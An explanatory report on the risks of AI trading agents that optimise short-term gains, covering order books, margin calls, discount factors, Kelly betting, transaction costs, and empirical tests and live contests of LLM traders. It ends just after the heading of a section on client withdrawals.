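# Risks of AI trading agents optimising short-term gains in interdependent financial markets

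## What is an AI trading agent, and what does it mean to optimise for the short term?

An AI trading agent is a computer system that chooses and places trades by itself, using either a policy it has learned from data or a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Algorithms have traded on exchanges for decades, but most follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. An AI trading agent has an objective, usually to make money, and works out how to pursue it. The people who build and use these agents often judge them on returns over days, weeks or a few months.

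Financial markets are interdependent. Every trade can move a price that other investors use to value what they own and decide how much they can borrow. An agent that earns a quick profit for its owner may therefore cause losses for people who never traded with it.

### How an order becomes a price

Most stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. A trader adds to the list with a limit order, which specifies a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades at once against the best offers on the list. The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, the ask is the lowest price any seller is offering, and the spread is the gap between them.

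Suppose the bids for a share are $99.99 for 200 shares, $99.97 for 300 and $99.90 for 500, the next bid is $99.85, and the lowest ask is $100.01. A market order to sell 1,000 shares uses up the top three bids. The seller receives about $99.94 a share on average, six cents less than the midpoint between the original best bid and ask. The best bid falls 14 cents, to $99.85, even though nothing about the company has changed. Economists call the price change a trade causes its price impact. New orders usually refill the book and reverse part of the move, but part of it often stays because other traders suspect that the seller knew something.

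If the order book had held twice as many shares at each price, the same order would have pushed the best bid down by nine cents instead of 14. A market has high liquidity when people can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, firms that post bids and asks at the same time and earn the spread between them. A market maker faces the risk that the price may fall while it holds shares it has just bought, and the risk that the person selling to it may have better information. When either risk grows, market makers tend to widen their spreads, offer smaller quantities or stop quoting, so liquidity can shrink just when many people want to sell.

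### Borrowing and margin calls

Investors can also trade with borrowed money. Leverage is the value of the assets an investor holds divided by the investor's own money. Someone who puts in $50,000, borrows $50,000 from a broker and buys $100,000 of shares has leverage of two. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $90,000, the debt is still $50,000, and the investor's own money has dropped to $40,000. The investor has lost 20% of their own money, and leverage has risen to 2.25 without any new borrowing.

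The broker protects its loan by requiring the investor's stake to stay above some fraction of the holding, say 25%. In this example the stake reaches that limit once the shares have lost a third of their value. If they lose 40%, the holding is worth $60,000 and the stake is $10,000, or about 17%. The broker then issues a margin call, a demand for more money. An investor who can't provide it must sell $20,000 of shares and repay part of the debt, which leaves a holding of $40,000 and a stake of 25%. If the investor does nothing, the broker can usually sell the shares itself. The sale happens whether or not anyone thinks the shares are cheap, and it has a price impact like any other sale.

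Private investors are borrowing more in this way. At the US retail broker Robinhood (2026), loans to customers against their investments reached $21.6 billion at the end of June 2026, up 127% in a year. The figure covers all customers, not agents in particular.

### Fixed rules, learned policies and language models

A fixed-rule algorithm follows steps that a person has specified. It might sell 500 shares every minute until a large holding is gone, or buy on one exchange whenever the same share costs more on another. It can be very fast and very complicated, and it can fail in ways its programmer never intended, but anyone with access to the code can read its strategy. In this report, the term "AI trading agent" does not include such programs.

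A reinforcement-learning trading agent starts without a strategy. Its designer specifies what it can observe, what actions it can take and what counts as reward, typically profit after each step. The agent then tries actions and shifts towards those that have earned reward. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, treats this as the main difference from earlier algorithmic trading, because the learning process can arrive at strategies that the people deploying the algorithm would not have envisioned. Those people still set the strategy's goal by choosing the reward.

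An LLM agent consists of a large language model and the software around it. At set times, or in response to an event, the software gathers prices, news, current positions, notes from earlier decisions and the owner's instructions into a text. The model uses this text to make a decision, which the software turns into an order, often after checking it against limits. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes this as a loop of perception, memory, reasoning and execution, and contrasts it with older financial models that produced a forecast and left the decision to something else. In many of these agents, the model stays the same between trades, and the written memory carries information from one trade to the next.

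In practice, these types of agent overlap. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a product that takes instructions in plain English. A customer can tell the agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, which leaves it nothing to decide. A customer can also set up a "Loop". One that checks the market each morning and trades when certain conditions hold is close to a fixed rule, while one that looks for opportunities all night leaves most of the strategy to the model. Developers can also train a language model further by reinforcement learning, with trading profit as the reward. The rest of the argument depends on who or what determined the strategy, and over what period the profits counted.

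### Q-learning and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning makes that period explicit. Q-learning, the method Goldstein and his co-authors use in their simulated markets, is a simple version of it. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation and an action. Each entry, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total payoff that will follow from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

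Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + g · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, such as "the price has just risen and I hold no shares", and a is the action it took, such as buying. The reward r is the profit or loss that followed immediately. The new situation is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for that situation across all available actions a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives a new experience relative to what it had already learned. The discount factor g, also between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The expression in square brackets is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it had expected.

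Depending on g, buying the same share at the same price and making the same profit can lead an agent to favour buying more or less than before. For example, let the current estimate for buying be 2, the immediate reward 1, the best entry in the next situation 3, and α 0.1. If g is 0.9, the new evidence gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is higher than the current estimate, so the estimate rises to 2.17. If g is 0, only the immediate reward of 1 counts, which is lower than the current estimate, so the estimate falls to 1.9.

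The agent also has to try actions that do not look best, or it would never correct its wrong estimates. Designers usually let it experiment often at first and less as it learns. A table works only when there are few situations, so larger systems use a neural network to estimate the same quantities.

Because the agent multiplies reward by g for every step of delay, a dollar of profit has a weight of 1 now, g one step later, g² two steps later, and so on. Let S be the sum of these weights. The terms after the first are the same series multiplied by g, so S = 1 + gS, which gives S = 1/(1 − g). With g at 0.9, the sum is 10, the same total weight as counting exactly ten steps in full and ignoring the rest. Researchers therefore say the agent has an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − g) steps, which is ten steps for 0.9, a hundred for 0.99 and a thousand for 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still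 count. At 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight and later steps carry the remaining 35%.

A discount factor, g, sets roughly how many steps ahead an agent looks, and the length of a step depends on how often the agent acts. Ten steps last ten milliseconds for an agent that acts every millisecond and two weeks for one that acts once each trading day. To look a year ahead, the daily agent needs g of about 0.996, while an agent that acts every second of the US trading day needs about 0.99999983. Learning becomes slower and noisier as g approaches 1, because each estimate depends on a long chain of later estimates that may also be wrong. Designers of fast agents therefore have a practical reason to choose a short horizon even if their clients care about the long run.

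A longer horizon changes what the agent does only if today's trade affects tomorrow's opportunities. If trades were free, never moved prices and could never exhaust the agent's capital, then taking the largest profit at each step would also produce the largest total, and the discount factor g would not matter. Real trades cost money, move prices, prompt other traders to respond and use up borrowing capacity. The discount factor determines how much weight the agent gives to the effects of these on later profits.

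### Three meanings of "short-term"

"Short-term" can describe any of three things about an agent. The reward horizon is how far ahead the agent's objective counts profits. The holding period is how long the agent keeps a position. The evaluation window is the period over which an owner or a benchmark measures the agent's results. Different people often control these three, which enter a learning agent and an LLM agent at different points.

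| | Reinforcement-learning trader | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward horizon | Reward function, discount factor, length of a training episode | Goal in the prompt; the reward, if developers trained the model on trading |
| Holding period | Mostly a result of learning, within limits such as trading costs or a forced sale at the close | Instructions, how often the software calls the model, exit rules |
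| Evaluation window | Length of the test on past data that decides which version goes live | Length of the contest or trial, or the owner's reporting schedule |

The reward horizon of an LLM agent is the hardest of these to determine because it usually isn't specified as a number, so an observer would have to infer it from what the agent does. An instruction to "make as much as possible by Friday" sets a clear horizon, but "grow my savings" leaves it open, and two models may interpret it differently. Memory can also shorten the horizon. If the notes that the model reads before each decision are mainly about yesterday's gains and losses, it may give those more attention than a distant goal mentioned once at the top of the prompt.

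Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2026, describes an investor, Colin Edsman, whose AI agents run on different schedules. One regularly scans the market for promising stocks and funds, one checks open positions each day before the close, and one writes a weekly performance report. The daily check determines how often the system can change its decisions, and the weekly report sets the period over which its performance is evaluated. Neither shows whether the system optimises for returns over the next week or the next decade, or how long it will hold what it buys.

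Trading speed is poor evidence of a short-term objective, because an agent's trading interval, holding period and reward horizon can be completely different lengths. An agent whose objective is its owner's wealth in a year's time may need to build up a large holding cheaply, and may trade every second in small pieces because one big order would have too much price impact. A market-making agent may keep each position for a few seconds and still have a year-long reward horizon, which gives it reason to turn down a profitable trade that carries a small risk of ruin. Conversely, an agent rewarded only for next month's return may hold the same share for three years because the forecast for the next month was good 36 times in a row.

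The evaluation window can override the other two. Suppose a firm trains twenty agents, all with a long reward horizon, and each month gives its money to the one with the best results for that month. This selection reintroduces the short horizon that the designers left out. The evaluation method can also favour short holding periods, even when nobody asked for them, because a test that leaves out transaction costs overstates the returns of agents that trade often. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues found had tested a system's trades in a full loop, 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

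### Who uses AI trading agents now

The most visible growth is among private investors. Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in late May 2026. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, and that the agents could trade the money without a person approving each transaction. By 29 July, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 customers with such accounts, and Roberts wrote that the number had passed 150,000 by late September. That week the company began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers a version that needs no technical skill, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time or require it to ask before each transaction. Other platforms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect their own agents.

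Agents still manage little money. In July their accounts held a little over $100 million, or about $1,000 each, compared with $369 billion across the whole platform. Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day in late September. That would be 200 times a day for each of 150,000 accounts, so the figure more plausibly includes all requests, such as requests for prices, than only completed trades. The US chief executive of Moomoo, a rival broker that introduced agentic trading in April, estimated in the Hindustan Times article that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026. This is an executive's forecast about his own product, but if it is even roughly right, agents could account for a noticeable share of retail trading well before they hold much retail wealth.

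The most often quoted figure is that 52% of financial firms already use agentic AI, meaning AI that can carry out a series of actions on its own. It comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), whose industry sample consisted of 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. The 52% combines 29% that were piloting the technology with 23% that had gone further. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the same firms more cautiously, as "already experimenting". The survey covers every use of AI in finance, and four of the five most common uses were in the back office, so it is very weak evidence that half of financial firms let agents trade, though it is good evidence that they are getting used to agents. Adoption has probably risen since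 the survey, which ran between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee dated 1 April, Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England wrote that firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Professional traders appear to expect slower change. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in late November that traders thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. Traders have an interest in this being true, but they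 also know what the job involves.

Reinforcement-learning traders are harder to count than LLM agents. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, so he and his colleagues study learning traders in simulated markets.

Short-term optimisation raises the questions of whether an agent serves its owner, who may be saving for something decades away, and how a market behaves when many such agents trade in it. An agent can benefit its owner while harming the market. For example, if it sells in the first seconds of a fall, it may save its owner money, but the sale may also push the price down further for everyone else.

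## Does maximising short-term returns pay for the agent's owner?

Under some conditions, an agent that looks only one period ahead can do as well for its owner as one that plans for decades. Economists proved this in the late 1960s, and their result is still the best argument for giving an agent a short reward horizon. Real trading breaks some of those conditions, and an agent can also pursue the wrong target within each period.

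### When looking one period ahead is enough

Jan Mossin in 1968, and Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton in 1969, worked out how someone investing for many years should divide their money between a risky asset, such as shares, and a safe one. In the simplest version, each period's return is independent of earlier returns, trading is free, and the investor has constant relative risk aversion. The last condition means the investor is equally willing to risk a given percentage of their wealth however rich they are. Someone who would hold half of $10,000 in shares would also hold half of $1 million that way.

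Under these assumptions, the investor loses nothing by planning one period at a time. Let G₁ be the factor by which wealth grows in the first period, such as 1.05 for a gain of 5%, G₂ the factor for the second, and so on up to the last period, T. Final wealth, W_T, is starting wealth, W₀, multiplied by all these factors. The investor wants to maximise the expected value of W_T^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more aversion to risk. Because returns are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

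E[W_T^(1−γ)] = W₀^(1−γ) × E[G₁^(1−γ)] × E[G₂^(1−γ)] × … × E[G_T^(1−γ)]

The portfolio the investor chooses for the fifth period affects only the fifth growth factor. The best plan for 30 years is therefore to choose the best portfolio for each period separately. When γ is 1, the investor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. The logarithm turns the product of growth factors into a sum, so planning one period at a time is optimal even if returns depend on the past.

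Merton also found that the share of wealth to hold in the risky asset equals its expected return above the safe rate, divided by γ times the variance of its return. If an investor with a γ of 3 expects shares to return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, with a volatility of 18%, the investor should hold 0.05 / (3 × 0.18²), or about 51%, of their wealth in shares. This percentage does not depend on how many years remain until the investor needs the money.

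An AI trading agent with a discount factor of 0 could choose the same portfolio as one with a discount factor of 0.999, as long as the reward includes the right penalty for risk. Their choices can differ if returns are predictable. For example, if high returns tend to follow falls in share prices, shares are less risky over long periods than over short ones. An investor whose relative risk aversion (γ) is above 1 should then usually hold more shares than would be best over a single period.

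### Why the highest expected profit can ruin the owner

Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any share of its owner's money at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each bet. The average profit is 20% of the stake, so an agent that maximises expected profit stakes everything each time. It still has money after ten bets only if it wins all ten, which has a probability of 0.6%.

If an agent has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet and stakes half its money each time, a win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The average gain is 10% a bet, but one win and one loss leave only 75% of the money. The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors, 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, which is −3.4% a bet. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how to maximise this growth rate. For an even-money bet, the share of its money the agent should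 stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 20% here.

| Stake per bet | Average gain per bet | Long-run log growth per bet | Average result of $100 after 100 bets | Median result of $100 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.4% | $1.4 million | $3.34 |
| 100% | 20% | total loss | $8.3 billion | $0 |

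The huge averages in the last two rows come from a tiny number of very lucky runs. An owner has only one run, and will probably end up near the median.

An agent with a longer reward horizon would make the same mistake if its reward were still dollar profit. Each extra dollar it stakes raises its expected wealth at every later step, so it would stake everything on each of the 100 bets. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would stake 20% if its reward were the logarithm of the growth factor. The mistake comes from maximising expected profit, which ignores compounding, so a designer can fix it by changing the reward without lengthening the horizon.

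Samuelson objected to treating Kelly's stake as right for everyone, because it is the best choice only for someone whose γ is 1. With a γ of 2, the best stake in this example is about 10%. The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its odds. If it estimates that it wins 60% of the time but the true figure is 55%, a 20% stake produces almost exactly zero growth. An estimate based on a few good months could easily be wrong by that much.

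### Trading costs link one period to the next

The classical result also assumes that trading costs nothing. When trades cost money and move prices, an agent that buys today pays those costs once for a position that may earn profits for weeks, so it has to estimate how long its reason for buying will last.

Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Pedersen solved a version of this problem in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (2013). In their model, the cost of a trade grows with the square of its size, as it might when larger orders move prices more. The best rule is to trade a fixed fraction of the way towards a target portfolio in each period. The target gives more weight to signals that predict returns for longer.

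Two signals might predict the same extra return for a share tomorrow, but the fast one loses half its strength each day and the slow one loses 2%. If trading were free, the agent would respond to both in the same way. In the model, trading costs multiply each signal's weight by 1/(1 + φc), where φ is the fraction of the signal that fades each day and c rises with those costs. If c is 4, the slow signal keeps 93% of its weight and the fast one 33%. At that cost level, an agent that does not discount later days moves 20% of the way to its target each day. On the first day, it therefore responds to the slow signal by buying 18.5% of what it would hold if trading were free, and to the fast one by buying 6.7%.

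An agent facing the same costs with a discount factor of 0 would buy 4.8% for either signal. It weighs the whole cost of the trade against one day's profit, so it trades too little, especially on the slow signal. If its reward left out costs, it would buy the full amount at once and trade far too much. A short horizon can therefore lead to too little trading or too much. When Gârleanu and Pedersen applied their rule to commodity futures, it earned more after costs than simpler strategies.

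News can quickly lose its value for predicting returns. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had a language model score the tone of headlines about 56 large US companies. Stocks with better scores did slightly better the next day, but 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed each day. A cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have erased the difference in returns between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stocks, and Wang's simulation charges at least 0.05%.

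### Strategies that look safe until they fail

An agent can earn steady profits by taking on a small risk of a very large loss. For example, it might sell options that insure other investors against a crash, and collect the premiums until a crash comes. Suppose such a strategy has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%, and otherwise gains 1%. Its expected return is −0.22% a month and, with compounding, the owner would lose about 10% a year in the long run.

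The strategy has a 78% chance of getting through a whole year without the large loss, in which case the owner sees a return of 12.7% and no losing months. The loss would be absent from 94% of three-month contests, 30% of five-year records and 9% of ten-year records. If a firm tries out 100 agents that use this strategy and keeps those with the smoothest first year, it will keep about 78 of them. This can happen without any agent deceiving anyone, because the evaluation period is too short to show the risk.

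Losses this concentrated already occur among LLM agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that users set up on a platform run by the researchers' own company. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let a trader bet on a price with high leverage. Most accounts held practice money but traded at live prices. Of 6,400 positions that closed between 8 June and 24 July 2026, the platform forcibly closed 205 (3.2%) because losses had used up most of the money behind them. Those 205 positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. The figure may be too low, since the practice system closed losing positions later than the real exchange would have.

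A small group of agents held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the forced closures. Their owners had configured them to follow recent price moves and to trade at the highest frequency setting. Agents with the same strategy but a lower frequency setting had no forced closures in 411 positions. The gap is very large, but it does not prove that frequent trading caused the losses, because owners chose these settings themselves.

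The agents also ignored volatility when sizing their positions. Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had moved in the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the top group as in the bottom group. Merton's formula implies that an investor who expects the same return from two assets with that difference in volatility should hold about 1/32 as much of the more volatile one. The agents' median position was instead larger in the top group, at $5,000 compared with $3,500 in the bottom group, and median leverage was five in both.

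### Retesting LLM traders over two decades

Researchers have built many LLM agents that seemed to beat the market, but usually tested them briefly and on few stocks. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) list one system tested for three months on three stocks and two tested for six months on five or six. They built a testing framework called FINSABER and used it to retest the two six-month systems, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem gives a language model a layered memory of past events, and FinAgent adds tools and can read charts.

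The FinMem paper reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, when simply holding the shares would have lost 20%. Li and colleagues repeated the test and got gains of 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o, both still better than holding Tesla. On Microsoft, however, FinMem lost 7% with one model and gained 13% with the other, while the shares gained 21%. Extending the test by two months also changed the agents' results considerably.

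Li and colleagues then ran tests across 2004 to 2024 with a wider choice of stocks, drawn from the S&P 500's members at the time. These included companies that later left the stock market, because a list of today's large companies leaves out most of the failures. With five stocks picked at random for each window, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1% a year. If the agents were as good as buying and holding, gaps this consistent would occur less than one time in a thousand.

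The researchers also tested four traders trained by reinforcement learning. On the same random stocks, these earned between 1.4% and 3.7% a year. Part of the shortfall against a buy-and-hold investor arose because they took less risk. But their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above the safe interest rate by volatility, were also lower, at most 0.18 compared with 0.32 for buying and holding.

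When the researchers chose stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent did earn more than buying and holding, 14.0% a year against 9.9%. But its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, against 0.38 for holding the stocks. Both LLM agents, FinAgent and FinMem, were too cautious in years when the market rose strongly and lost too much in years when it fell. FinMem also traded so often that the share of its money it spent on commissions was five to nine times FinAgent's.

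GPT-4o's training data covered much of the period and may have included how some of these stocks performed. This should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it.

### Newer models against the index

Wang tested more recent models, though not the flagships of late 2026. Six models, ranging from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones, each managed a simulated $100,000. They traded shares in 56 large US companies once a week over three periods: most of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The table shows average returns in runs where Wang hid company names and dates from the models. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

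| | 2 January to 11 November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| SPY | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

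The agents did well in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half their money out of shares, which an owner could have done without an AI. Wang separated this effect from skill by estimating each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year. The agents' individual trades did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same industry on the same days.

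In 2020 the agents also reacted badly to the crash. When the market peaked on 19 February, they had an average of 69% of their money in shares. They had cut this to 14% by the time the market bottomed on 23 March, and had raised it to only 42% by the end of June, when most of the recovery was over. The trend-following rule earned far more, but its 67% return is partly due to hindsight, because the 56 companies are those that are large today. An equal investment in all of them would have returned 40% that year.

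### Luck and leaked information

Two of Wang's runs with the same model over the same period, differing only in a random starting number, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run per model would partly reflect luck.

Skill takes a very long time to detect in returns. With one year of daily results, Wang's estimates of alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year. Statisticians usually want an effect to be about twice its standard error before they trust it, and the error shrinks with the square root of the length of the record. An owner would therefore need about 23 years of data to confirm a real advantage of 3 points a year. More frequent trades would help only if each one added independent evidence, and trades made on the same day often depend on the same market move.

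Judging a strategy by a single year can also mislead the agent's owner, because the same rule can help in one year and hurt in another. In a separate test with nine stocks and funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash. This raised its return by 11.9 percentage points in 2022 and cut it by 21.4 percentage points in 2020.

A test on past data can also give an agent information from the future. Many tests match news to prices by date, so an agent trading at Tuesday's close can read headlines from Tuesday evening. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% a trade when Wang matched news to prices by date, but it lost 0.07% when Wang used the actual publication times and let it trade from the next morning.

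Models may also have memorised past price moves. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given no data, its guesses about how individual stocks moved in 2022 had a correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training data ended. Giving the model the stocks' real names did not improve its forecasts, so memorisation probably did little to distort this test, though it could matter more in others. Of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested a full trading system, 50 reported keeping their training and test data in chronological order, and 48 reported controlling for failed companies dropping out of the data.

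### Contests with real money

Live trading avoids leaks because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six leading models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures for a little over two weeks. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models made a decision every two or three minutes, with the single goal of maximising profit. They could use leverage, and they received a running Sharpe ratio to discourage reckless bets.

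ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro $5,445, Grok 4 $4,208 and GPT-5 $4,126. Four of the six models lost money, and together the six lost 30% of their starting funds.

One of Claude's trades shows how misleading an early result can be. With about $10,300 in its account, Claude bought $67,000 of Bitcoin and set an automatic sale that would limit the loss to about $1,000, a tenth of the account. The price rose, and the position closed within 16 hours at a profit of roughly $1,800. Just before the position closed, less than two and a half days into the contest, the account was up 23%, but two weeks later it was down 42%.

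Eight models then traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four contests, each with different instructions. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that they lost about a third of their capital overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. In one contest Qwen traded 1,418 times, while Grok 4.20 traded 158 times and had the best result of the series. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder as saying that Grok made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%. If both counts are right, the other seven models made a profit in only two of their 28 attempts.

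Grok's impressive record comes from four contests in similar stocks over two weeks, which is much weaker evidence than four independent successes. During the first season, Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and listed the short evaluation period among the contest's flaws. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle compared 11 trading contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. Some models are likely to win whenever many make risky bets, so an owner should pay more attention to the median than to the winner.

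Other 2026 tests also produced mostly poor results. In the options-trading benchmark *LiveOption* (2026), LLM agents' typical returns were negative in every task. Barton and colleagues report that 16% of 3,505 accounts made a profit in a 21-day contest with real cryptocurrency. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a price had to rise by almost 5% after an agent bought for it to break even. On their later futures platform, 15% of active agents made a profit over one week in August, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents bet on rising prices more often, which may explain part of that gap. But the agents had also lost $217,000 between June and late July, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

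The clearest success among the new results comes from *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that a practice account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. The account also fell further from its peak than SPY did. The result is weak evidence for LLM traders because the account ran on fixed fallback rules, and the researchers tested the versions that used language models only by replaying past data. The gain may reflect buying recent winners in a rising market more than an LLM's judgement.

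Barton and colleagues had three models, including Claude Fable 5, choose trades in 416 situations recorded from their platform. The quality of the choices was almost identical, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as one of the others. The test covered very short-term trades, where there may be little to predict, so stronger models might still have an advantage over longer periods. Public evidence also underrepresents profitable agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argued in a blog post quoted by Business Standard that anyone whose LLM agent starts to make money will keep quiet about it.

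### Do longer holding periods pay better?

Barton and colleagues have some evidence that agents do worse on positions they hold only briefly. On the futures platform, positions that agents held for at least a day had a median return of 0.23% of the account, while those they held for less than an hour lost 0.15%. But an agent may close a position early because it is losing money, and forced closures can end the worst positions quickly. Losses may therefore cause short holding periods as well as result from them.

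The agents also often failed to keep their gains. Within 24 hours of opening, 43% of positions had been up by at least 3%, but almost half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that an automatic order to sell after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding forced closures. None of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable, so changing when the agents sold would not have made up for their lack of a reason to buy.

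None of these experiments changed only an agent's reward horizon and kept everything else the same. They show that many agents trade too often, take too much risk or have no real advantage over the market, but not how much of the resulting losses a longer horizon would prevent. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning different reward horizons to copies of the same agent and judging them over the same several years.

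## Why might short-horizon traders copy each other and leave prices wrong?

If an AI trading agent pushes a share's price too high or too low, other traders could profit by trading against it, and their trades would move the price back. Since 1990, economists have found several ways in which this correction can fail when traders have short horizons. Each breaks a chain of expectations that links the price to the share's fundamental value, meaning what it is worth given the income it will pay. A trader who plans to sell the share in an hour has to estimate its price in an hour. That price depends on what the next buyers expect to sell it for, and so on until the share pays its income. According to an old argument, an unbroken chain of short-term traders should therefore arrive at the fundamental value, just as an investor who holds the share for 50 years would.

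### Betting against a mistake that may get worse

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes a market with two assets that pay the same income for ever. One always costs $1, like money in a savings account. The other also has a fundamental value of $1, but its supply is fixed, so its price depends on demand. Some buyers are noise traders, who mistake meaningless signals for information and are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. The others understand the market perfectly. All of them dislike risk and have to sell after one period.

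If the second asset falls to 85 cents, the informed traders know it is a bargain. But when they sell in the next period, the noise traders may be even more pessimistic and the price may be 80 cents. De Long and his co-authors call this noise-trader risk. It makes the informed traders buy less, so the price stays wrong.

The size of the error is easy to work out when the noise traders' mistakes average zero. Let r be the income per period, P the average price, v the variance of the next period's price and A the traders' aversion to risk. Compared with putting the same money in the safe asset, holding the risky one earns an extra r(1 − P) per period on average. Each trader buys an amount equal to this extra gain divided by A × v. If there is one unit of the asset per trader, supply equals demand when r(1 − P) = A × v, so:

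P = 1 − A × v / r

If the income is 5 cents, the price has a standard deviation of 5 cents and A is 2, the average price is 90 cents, a 10% discount even though the income is certain. If the standard deviation doubles, the discount quadruples to 40%.

An investor who never had to sell could remove the discount. They could borrow a unit of the safe asset, sell it for $1, buy the other asset for 90 cents and keep the difference. The income from the asset they bought would always cover the income they owed on the one they borrowed. Traders with long but limited horizons fall between this investor and short-horizon traders, because they collect more income while they wait and have more chances to sell at a good price. De Long and colleagues conclude that noise-trader risk seriously deters informed traders only when mistakes last about as long as those traders' horizon, or longer, so an error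 that usually disappears within an hour should not deter an agent that can wait a week.

Closed-end funds provide some evidence for this theory. These funds own shares in other companies, and their own shares trade on an exchange, but investors normally can't redeem them for cash from the fund. The funds' fundamental value is easy to check, yet in the early 1970s many sold for 20–30% less than the value of the shares they owned. Fees and taxes may explain part of the gap, but it narrows sharply when a fund announces that it will let investors redeem their shares at full value. The theory predicts this narrowing because traders then know when the mispricing will end.

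### When clients withdraw their money after a loss

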